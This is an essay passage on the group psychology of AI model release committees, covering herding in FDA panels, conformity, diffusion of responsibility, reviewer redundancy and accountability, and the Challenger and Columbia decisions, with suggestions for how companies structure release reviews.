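Herding is hard to tell from honest agreement because members who read the same strong evidence will often vote alike. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd*, separated the two using the 2007 change from voting in turn to voting at the same time. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at the same time.

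In their model, each member has a private signal about whether "yes" is the correct answer, and votes yes if that seems likely enough. Some members use only their own signal, while others also learn from the votes they have heard. The simultaneous votes show how accurate and cautious members are when they cannot follow anyone. The order of the earlier, sequential votes shows how much extra agreement built up as members voted in turn.

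Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account. But only about 9% of the sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. Herd votes were much less common because earlier votes usually matched the member's own evidence. On a panel of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question, which is enough to hide a lone dissent or tip a close result.

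Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be open to influence (55% versus 38%). Simultaneous voting did better on average than sequential voting, and Newham and Midjord attribute this to the rare cases in which sequential voters herded on the wrong answer. The advantage was largest when members had poor information, as a release panel does when a model has a capability that nobody has tested before.

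Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 panel meetings from 1999 to 2016. They think members have less reason to question their colleagues beforehand if they expect to hear those colleagues' votes. After the switch, members put more of their questions to one another, and quiet members spoke more. Discussions also covered more topics, measured by how widely the words varied in meaning. This broader discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

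The two studies may describe parts of the same process. Newham and Midjord's model leaves out discussion, so some of what it counts as herding could come from members who had learned too little before they voted. Under both explanations, panels that voted in turn lost information.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analyzed a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005 and found that members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This doesn't fit a simple account of herding, in which later speakers would follow earlier ones and end up in the majority. However, the analysis included only votes on which somebody dissented, which leaves out the unanimous votes where herding would be strongest.

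### Did the advice improve?

More disagreement is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Chan and Markou checked what happened to drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. Companies or regulators later took 6 of the 70 drugs from before the change (8.6%) off the market over safety or efficacy, compared with 5 of the 145 from after it (3.4%). Among drugs that started without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 33% of those from before the change later received one, compared with 9% of those from after it.

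Panels seem to have achieved this by becoming better at telling safe drugs from unsafe ones. They didn't become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity improved while their criterion stayed about the same.

The evidence is limited because all the panels switched at once, leaving no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time. The fall in withdrawals is also based on eleven drugs and was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for time on the market, though the fall in new boxed warnings was. No one can count the good drugs that panels wrongly rejected, because most never reached patients. Still, the change costs almost nothing, so a company doesn't need much proof before copying it.

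### When the agency overrules its panel

Panels only advise the FDA, and how often the agency departs from their recommendations gives some idea of how much influence an advisory vote has. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The agency went against the panel 22% of the time, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, a summary by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In three-quarters of those cases, or about one decision in six overall, the FDA was more restrictive than the panel. It was more lenient in about one decision in eighteen.

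Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was also less likely than its panels to order new safety changes for drugs already on sale, so it wasn't simply more cautious than they were. In both situations, the agency tended to leave things as they were.

A later study seems to contradict the first result, largely because it followed drugs for longer. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes from 2010 to 2021, and that when the agency disagreed with a panel over a new drug, it usually approved the drug. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting after a year, so they counted a disagreement whenever a panel supported a drug but approval took longer. Daval and colleagues followed drugs until November 2022. By then the FDA had approved 97% of the new drugs that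 panels had supported and a third of those they had opposed.

Approval after a negative vote took a median of nearly two years, which left time for new evidence to appear, so many of these decisions did not simply override the panel. But the FDA rarely asked the panel to review the new evidence. An AI company could similarly fix some of the faults its advisers found and then release the model without consulting them again.

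The FDA's restraint may not carry over to companies. The agency takes public blame for a harmful drug and earns no profit from a successful one. A company earns revenue from a release, so I expect chief executives who overrule a safety panel to tend to do so in favor of release.

Unanimity also makes advice more influential. In Chan and Markou's data, the FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. When herding makes a divided panel unanimous, it therefore gives the panel's advice more influence while making it less informative.

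The agency can also influence the advice by choosing when to ask for it. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Officials have also disagreed about whether panels should vote. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate* describes a proposal by Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, to replace "gladiator votes" on a single question with more discussion. In February 2024, other officials defended voting because it makes a panel's view clear (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs.

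Panels still voted on individual products in the summer of 2026, including treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In July a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or effective, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before that meeting. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new voting members and consumer representatives. The agency still decides which questions go to the panels and who sits on them.

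### Pressure from peers and from leaders

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would follow a group that was plainly wrong. He asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors posing as students had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Subjects went along with the group on about 37% of these trials, although people working alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

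The variations on the experiment are more useful for designing a committee. One opponent had almost no effect on subjects' answers, two had some, and three had nearly the full effect. When a single ally gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only a quarter as often. Conformity also fell sharply when subjects could write their answers privately. A release panel member with doubts might therefore speak up more readily after an anonymous straw poll showed that someone else had doubts too.

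Asch's subjects were among strangers and had nothing at stake. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that subjects conformed on 33% of trials, or 25% when paid for correct answers. Reviewers who care about safety might conform less, but they also have to keep working with the people they contradict.

Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2013) prompted some team leaders to feel powerful, for example by having them write about a time when they had power over others. Those leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone on the team could contribute. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct, which she denies, in other papers, so independent replication of this study would be especially valuable.

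Blinder and Morgan found that having a designated leader didn't improve a group's results. But the leaders in their experiment couldn't hire or dismiss anyone, so the finding may not apply when the leader is also the boss.

*Information Aggregation in Debate* (2011) lists remedies that the psychologist Irving Janis suggested for groups that agree too easily. They include appointing a devil's advocate, splitting the committee into smaller groups, and having members report privately to the leader. Private reports should help members who are afraid of looking foolish in front of colleagues, but not those who are afraid of the leader.

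### Should individual votes be public?

Concern for reputation can distort votes even if members share all their evidence. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank (2007) modelled experts who want a good decision but also want to look well informed. Because well-informed people tend to agree, open disagreement suggests that some members are poorly informed. The committee therefore has a reason to appear united. It is also drawn to unconventional decisions, since outsiders will assume that only strong evidence could have led to one. At a company that releases nearly every model, this preference for unconventional decisions would favour holding a model back.

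Gilat Levy (2007) compared secret and public votes in committees whose members care about their careers. When votes are secret, members lean toward the outcome that the voting rule already favors, so they vote against a reform more often if it needs a supermajority. Public votes make reform more likely, but secret votes combined with the right rule can produce better decisions. By the same reasoning, secrecy would make a panel more reluctant to release models if release needs many approvals, and more willing if blocking needs many objections.

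Publishing names creates a different risk, because the public can blame individual members for approving something harmful. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* uses FDA panels as an example of committees whose members care whether their own vote was right. In a large committee, one vote seldom changes the result, so members have more reason to protect themselves than to help the group. The effect looks modest in practice. Newham and Midjord estimated that the average panellist votes yes when the chance that yes is right exceeds 58%, compared with 50% for a neutral voter.

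The FDA argues that votes should be public so that each opinion is clear and belongs to a named expert. Urfalino and Costa add that outsiders can then compare votes with members' interests, and that secrecy often fails because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew a distinction that seems to me the most useful guide. Some interests, such as those created by a threat or a bribe, affect a voter only if somebody else learns how they voted, so a secret ballot removes them. Others, such as owning shares that will rise if the vote goes a certain way, remain even if nobody finds out, and secrecy merely hides them. A company that wants to protect its reviewers from retaliation should therefore keep their individual votes from the person who could retaliate. If its main worry is their financial ties, disclosure makes more sense.

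### A panel that advises the person who appoints it

OpenAI's SAG, whose members need the chief executive or a designee to renew their posts each year, combines all three reasons for following others. I know of no study of a panel quite like it, so any prediction about it from the existing evidence is an inference.

I expect SAG members to dissent less than FDA panellists do. The FDA's outside experts have jobs elsewhere and serve for four years, whereas a SAG member who opposes a launch may face the same executive at the next renewal and in their ordinary work. The pressure should be greatest when the evidence is ambiguous and leadership has already announced a launch date. Members who feel it could still raise a serious objection but describe it as a condition, which OpenAI's request for "non-disruptive" recommendations already encourages.

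Even mild pressure to approve could greatly increase unsafe releases. The three reviewers from the previous section each approve 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones when they follow their own evidence. If each reviewer instead approved one time in four when they would otherwise object, because they know what the executive wants, a majority vote would release 35% of unsafe models, up from 10%. Wrongful holds of safe models would fall only from 2.8% to 1.6%.

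The pressure need not favour release. If the same members know that the chief executive wants a pause, they may find reasons to support one. An executive who fears a disaster also has good reason to want honest advice, and experienced safety researchers can find other jobs. These considerations weaken the prediction, though they depend on who holds the posts in a given year.

Voting simultaneously would stop SAG members from copying one another, but it wouldn't help much if the chief executive sees each vote afterwards. Under Bentham's distinction, the executive would receive the count and the reasons without the names, and the SSC would receive the names. In a small group the executive might still guess who objected, so it would be safer for someone else to decide on renewals.

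A company could also measure how much members follow others. Before each meeting, each member would write down and seal an estimate of the probability of serious harm. After the decision, somebody outside management would compare the estimates with the positions members took in the meeting. If members' positions kept moving towards the leader's view when no new evidence had come up, the company would have good reason to suspect that members were deferring.

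## Does shared responsibility make reviewers less careful?

Reviewers may read a safety report less closely because colleagues are reading it too, even if they never defer to those colleagues. They may feel less responsible for the outcome, expect less blame if it goes badly, think their own vote will not change the result, or expect somebody else to catch what they miss. These reasons often occur together, but they call for different remedies. For example, naming one accountable person should make that person feel more responsible, but it gives everyone else a better reason to rely on them.

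### Bystanders and appointed reviewers

The best-known evidence on shared responsibility comes from staged emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the other voices, a recording, then began to choke and call for help as if having an epileptic seizure. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

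The students who stayed in their rooms cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help and had never decided against it.

The victim needs only one person to act. If each of *n* listeners independently helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. This is 84% for five listeners who each have a 31% chance of helping, and 86% for two who each have a 62% chance, so extra listeners made almost no difference to the victim's chances by the end of the seizure. But they did make help slower. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had gone for help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

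Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It was weaker when the situation was dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers.

Unlike bystanders, release reviewers usually know one another. The company has also assigned them the job, they have days or weeks to do it, and they can ask colleagues what they have checked. These differences should all make the bystander effect smaller. But a reviewer who objects alone may not be able to stop a release, whereas one bystander's phone call is enough to bring an ambulance.

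Research on office workers is more relevant. For *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) surveyed teams at a large electronics company and ran two experiments. When several employees knew about a problem, each was less willing to raise it. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019) reported that this held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues got on well with managers, since any of them could easily pass on the news. At an AI company, executives could therefore learn late about a worrying test result that the whole evaluation team knows about, because each tester assumes that someone else has mentioned it.

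### "It would have happened anyway"

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech tested what people do when their choice probably won't affect the outcome. Each of 252 subjects could take €10 or get nothing. For subjects who decided alone, taking the money meant a healthy mouse would die, and 46.0% took it. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight died if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but subjects learned this only afterwards.)

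Subjects took the money more often when they thought it less likely that the other seven would all spare the mice. The 13-point gap may understate the effect of the group setting, because group members were risking eight mice rather than one. Falk and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that only 8.9% of people deciding alone would have let eight mice die for €10.

They repeated the experiment with donations. Subjects could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer, and a group's donation went through only if all eight members gave up the €10. Of the subjects who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When group members decided one after another, 72.1% kept it. Once one member had kept the money and so cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept theirs too.

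In the first round, 43.3% of the people who went first in these sequences kept the money, a rate close to that of people deciding alone. But of the 17 who gave it up, 15 then saw a later member destroy the donation. In the second round, 76.7% of first movers kept the money. Similarly, an advisory panel member who objects to a release and sees leadership go ahead anyway may put less effort into the next objection.

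How well these results apply to release committees depends on the voting rule. In the experiments, any participant could cause the harm, and nobody could prevent it alone. If a release needs every reviewer's approval, any reviewer can block it, so none can truthfully say it would have happened anyway. A member of OpenAI's SAG can say this, because leadership may decide without the group. A member of a majority-rule panel who expects to lose the vote can say it too, as can a company that expects a rival to release a similar model.

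The strategic voters described earlier also ask whether their vote is pivotal, but they do so to judge whether the model is safe. Falk's subjects already knew what harm they might cause, and they justified it by thinking that others would cause it anyway.

### Passing on the blame

People can also reduce their share of the blame by letting someone else decide. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four to divide 20 points. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and the second player and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also hand the choice to the second, who gained as much from the unfair split. In some sessions, one of the two players who stood to lose could then give up 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

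The share of first players who handed over the choice rose from 17% without punishment to 56% with it. First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they handed over the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost only 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. Handing over the choice was therefore the most profitable option, and when Bartling and Fischbacher had people play ten rounds, more of them did so in later rounds.

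The first player could also leave the choice to a die. This shifted less of the blame, and first players lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split. People seem to want to blame a person, and they mostly blame whoever made the final decision.

OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive name a designee to make release decisions. Expertise or a conflict of interest can be a good reason to delegate, but delegating could also shield a chief executive from blame after they have set the launch date and testing budget. This protection may be weaker than in the experiment, where students punished strangers for one unfair choice in a small game, because a board or court could investigate who set the deadline. Even so, a company that delegates the decision should record which constraints the chief executive imposed.

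### Three reviewers in a row

Many companies send a release through several reviews, and each reviewer knows that others will check the same model. Suppose that a reviewer working alone catches 80% of serious faults and misses 20%. As in the earlier unanimity example, three equally careful and independent reviewers who can each stop the release together miss only 0.8%. If each relaxes and catches only 60%, they together miss 6.4%, which is still much better than one careful reviewer. The advantage disappears when

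*(1 − c)³ = 0.2*

where *c* is the share of faults that each reviewer catches. This happens when *c* is about 41.5%. If each catches less than that, the three together do worse than the one.

Sharing responsibility can give reviewers an incentive to be much less careful. When two colleagues each independently catch 80% of faults, a third reviewer's work matters only for the 4% that both would miss, so checking is worth one twenty-fifth of what it would be worth to a reviewer working alone. The two colleagues can reason the same way about their own checking.

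Suppose that halving the chance of missing a fault always takes the same number of extra hours. A lone reviewer stops when that chance falls to 20%, because further work no longer seems worthwhile. If three reviewers care just as much about the outcome but count on one another, they stop when the chance that all three miss a fault is 20%. If they reduce their effort equally, each catches 41.5% of faults, and the company is no better protected than it would be with one reviewer.

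This result comes only from reviewers relying on each other. If each reviewer also cares a third as much, because the blame would be split three ways, they stop checking when their combined chance of missing a problem is 60%. In this example, relying on colleagues cancels the benefit of adding reviewers, and also sharing the blame makes three reviewers much worse than one.

The answer depends on the assumptions about effort. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal model, shows that adding team members improves reliability only if each person saves a lot of effort by being slightly less careful, because then nobody becomes much less careful. This could be true of a review in which the last few percent of faults take most of the time to find.

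When reviewers share blind spots, a smaller drop in care is enough to make three reviewers worse than one. If 15% of faults leave no trace in the evaluation report, three reviewers who each catch less than about 52% of all faults will together catch fewer than a lone reviewer who catches 80%.

Even if shared responsibility makes some reviewers less careful, a chain of reviews catches at least as many faults as its most careful member would alone, provided that this person keeps up their effort and can stop the release. If one reviewer catches 80% of faults and the other two catch only 20% each, all independently, the chain misses 12.8%.

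### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Guards may shirk when they know others are on duty, each new recruit might be working for the attackers, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Similarly, an AI company might plan riskier releases because it trusts its many layers of review.

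Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on the numbers in his example. In that example, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder versions in which each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

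| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the milder versions more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. In all three versions, a second guard helps. The versions differ on the effect of a fourth and fifth, and no public data could show which is right. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires*. Shirking wasted some of the extra manpower, but security fell because attackers infiltrated the force after managers had hired more guards than they could supervise.

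Bunn also pointed out that more guards can make each one more effective. Guards at some plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and with more colleagues they might stay and fight. A lone safety reviewer facing a determined chief executive may feel similarly outmatched. This is a reason to have at least two or three reviewers, even if each is a little less careful as a result.

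This is still mostly theory. According to a transcript in *Insider Threats* (2017), from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, Sagan called the exchange with Bunn "more theoretical" and said that good empirical work on insider threats had been lacking.

### What accountability does to judgment

Making one named person answer for the decision could counter any loss of care from shared responsibility, but the effect depends on how that person is held accountable. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most carefully when they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that someone is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate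 reason to ask, and judges how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

Under other conditions, people become defensive. If they know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their position towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments to support what they did. *Do the Right Thing* found the first problem among advertising agency professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

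Judging a release reviewer by results is especially risky because a wrongful release that causes a disaster could end their career, while a wrongful hold mostly annoys colleagues. A reviewer who thinks the disgrace would be 100 times as bad for them as the annoyance will approve any model with less than a 1% chance of severe harm. If they think it would be 1,000 times as bad, their limit is 0.1%. In the first section's example, where waiting would forgo $1 billion of benefit and the harm would cost $200 billion, the right limit was 0.5%, which the reviewer's personal limit would match only by luck.

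Judging the process avoids this problem, but *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the research, describes weaknesses in that approach too. One likely weakness in this setting is that a reviewer may follow every required step and still miss a danger the procedure was not designed to find.

### Named managers in British banks

Britain introduced personal accountability on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to hold individual executives responsible for decisions that had passed through committees. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager. A bad outcome may start the investigation, but the legal test is whether the manager took reasonable steps to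 prevent the breach.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because firms have little reason to tell their supervisor that its rules don't work. The regime also applied to all UK banks at once, so there was no comparison group.

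One enforcement case involved a go or no-go decision. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many then could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure that TSB's main supplier gave the bank enough assurance that it was ready. Abarca was already personally accountable under the regime before the launch, yet he relied too much on what somebody else told him. The fine may have made other managers check more carefully, but one case is not enough to establish that.

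### A safety officer and a chain of committees

Anthropic's RSO and chief executive must both approve each release. The RSO resembles a senior manager under the British regime, since a named officer can't easily claim that the committee decided. But each approver might assume that the other has studied the hardest part of the evidence, and the RSO probably knows what the chief executive wants. Going by Lerner and Tetlock's findings, the RSO would judge better if they wrote down a decision and their reasons before hearing the chief executive's view, and then had to explain them to a well-informed person outside management.

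The officer also needs enough time, staff and authority to do the job. Otherwise the officer mainly serves as someone for the company to blame, and Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest that the public might accept that blame. The chief executive should therefore remain answerable for the deadline, the testing budget and the choice of officer.

At OpenAI, responsibility is spread across the SAG, leadership and the SSC. SAG members may soften an objection they are unsure of because leadership and the SSC can still stop the release. Leadership can point to the SAG's recommendation, and the SSC may assume that any serious fault would already have come up. Suppose the SAG would catch 80% of faults if it were the only reviewer but catches only 60% when others review after it, and that leadership and the SSC each catch 20% of the faults that reach them. Together, the three would miss 0.4 ×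 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%, of faults, compared with 20% for a careful SAG alone. This assumes that leadership acts on every fault the SAG reports, which the framework does not require.

A company could reduce this reliance by giving each body its own task. The staff group could answer for whether the tests are valid, the executive for whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and the board committee for rechecking a few results it selects itself. But if the tasks don't overlap at all, only one body has a chance to catch each fault. For the most dangerous capabilities, it would be safer for two bodies to examine the same evidence and each record its findings before seeing the other's.

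Bunn suggested using mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to stage from time to time, to learn how the number of guards affects performance. An AI company could plant known errors in practice reports and count how many each reviewer finds when working alone and when they believe that others will check after them. Guards know when an attack is a test, so they are less likely to shirk during it. Reviewers would probably also shirk less on practice reports if they could tell them from real ones.

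## Why do committees miss warnings that someone already has?

Careful reviewers can approve a dangerous release even when someone in the company already has evidence against it. A reviewer may know something important and not mention it, or a manager may decide not to pass a warning upwards. The committee may also hear the warning and demand more proof than anyone can supply.

### Facts that only one member knows

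Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model, and eleven equally important facts bear on the decision. Four favour release, and all three reviewers know them from the main evaluation report. Seven favour delay. Everyone knows one of these, but each of the other six has reached only one reviewer, perhaps through a customer's complaint or a test that finished late.

| Reviewer | Facts for release | Facts for delay |
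|---|---|---|
| A | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D2, D3 |
| B | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D4, D5 |
| C | R1, R2, R3, R4 | D1, D6, D7 |
| All three together | 4 facts | 7 facts |

Three reviewers may all know the same four facts for release, while each also knows three facts for delay that the others don't. Each reviewer then favours release, although their combined knowledge favours delay. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A straw poll would not reveal it, because nobody disagrees.

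The table adapts an example from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). The researchers asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though they had all the facts between them and the researchers had warned them that members might know different things.

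One of the two reasons Stasser and Titus proposed is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each reviewer in the example has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time. On average, the group would hear 2.6 facts for release and 2.5 for delay, so the clear case for delay would look like a tie. On a committee of nine where six of the facts for delay were still known to only one member each, the averages would be 3.8 for release and 2.8 for delay. Adding members who have read only the main report can therefore make it harder to notice a warning that only one member knows about.

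Committees also miss warnings because people mostly mention facts that support what they already prefer. If the three reviewers mention facts for release 40% of the time and facts for delay 20% of the time, the group hears an average of 3.1 facts for release and 1.7 for delay.

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Communicating by computer rather than in person made no difference.

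Groups decide better when they discuss facts that only some members know. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed. But other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly if they discussed every fact, because members judge new facts in the light of their first preference.

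These experiments show how badly a discussion can go when researchers deliberately arrange the facts to mislead each member. Nobody knows how often a real release panel faces such an arrangement. It seems most likely when a company divides its testing among specialist teams and then gives every reviewer the same summary.

### Why discussion strengthens the first impression

Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. In the early 1960s, James Stoner found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. In later experiments, groups that began cautious became more cautious. Stasser and Titus saw the effect whether or not every member had all the facts. When students had all the facts, discussion raised support for the best candidate from 67% to 85%. In one set of groups whose members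 each had only some of the facts, it raised support for a worse candidate from 61% to 75%.

Discussion can make committee members who already agree more confident and move them further towards the view they share. One explanation is that they often have different reasons for that view, so a reviewer who mildly favours release hears two colleagues' reasons for it and leaves more confident. Another is that people compare themselves with the group and move towards the position it seems to value. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg found that both contribute and that the exchange of arguments usually has the larger effect. A committee's confidence at the end of a meeting is therefore weak evidence that it examined the case well.

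The psychologist Irving Janis offered a broader account in 1972. After studying failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, he argued that close-knit groups under stress can value agreement so much that they stop testing their plans. He called this groupthink. Later work supported only part of the theory. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993) objected that most of the evidence came from case studies of known disasters, and found little support for the full model. When Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) analysed historical accounts of government decisions, they found that faulty procedures and biased leadership predicted groupthink, but closeness and stress did not. Companies can use this finding because procedures are easier to change than how close reviewers are to each other.

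### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

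They gave this advice by teleconference. The sociologist Diane Vaughan counted 34 participants, all from Thiokol and two NASA centres, Marshall and Kennedy. The call didn't include Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the senior official above him. After an earlier call that afternoon, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and recommended telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* records Reinartz confirming to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

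Aldrich and Moore did not know the history of the joint either. Marshall had formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals, and its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The papers certifying that Challenger was ready did not mention the problem.

During the main call, Mulloy and a colleague challenged Thiokol's evidence. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, testified that NASA had told the company to reassess its data because its recommendation was not "considered acceptable". A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. Their data could not prove that. If the evidence leaves a 30% chance of disaster, nobody can prove either that the launch is safe or that it will fail, so the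 side that has to prove its case loses the argument.

Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Two engineers repeated their objections. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, called for a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers all voted to launch, and nobody asked the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, NASA heard only that Thiokol now recommended launching.

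The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision would have been very unlikely to launch Challenger if they had known all the facts. This makes structure the main cause, because two layers of managers turned a warning into an approval. The evidence was also weak, partly because of how the engineers presented it. The Commission noted that the seals had shown heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above. On the call before the launch, the engineers had compared flights with damage and left out most of the flights without damage, which hid the pattern.

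In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept the damage one flight at a time. Each time, engineers analysed it, judged it tolerable and used that judgment as the starting point for the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and she disputed the idea that managers had knowingly taken a risk to keep to the schedule. On the night of the call, the managers demanded the kind of numerical evidence that NASA's engineers normally demanded of one another, and they believed they were following the rules.

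The Rogers Commission also found that managers had gradually come to treat a faulty joint as an acceptable risk. But if Vaughan is right, a better reporting line is less likely to have saved the crew, because Aldrich and Moore might have applied the same standards to the same inconclusive charts. An AI company could also gradually accept more risk if its committee accepts a small failure in one model's safety tests and then compares the next model with that one. To prevent this, the committee could compare each model with a fixed limit that it set before any model had failed.

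### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reproduces part of the official investigation. They could not see how much damage the foam had done. Hot gas entered the wing when Columbia returned on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

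Staff made three separate attempts to get better pictures during the 16-day flight. Bob Page, who chaired the group studying the launch film, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, about using classified military equipment to photograph the wing. Hale agreed to pursue it, according to a case study by NASA (2013). Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team analysing the damage, asked for pictures through his own engineering managers. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures, but did not ask the team analysing the damage. She found nobody who claimed to need the pictures and ended the effort.

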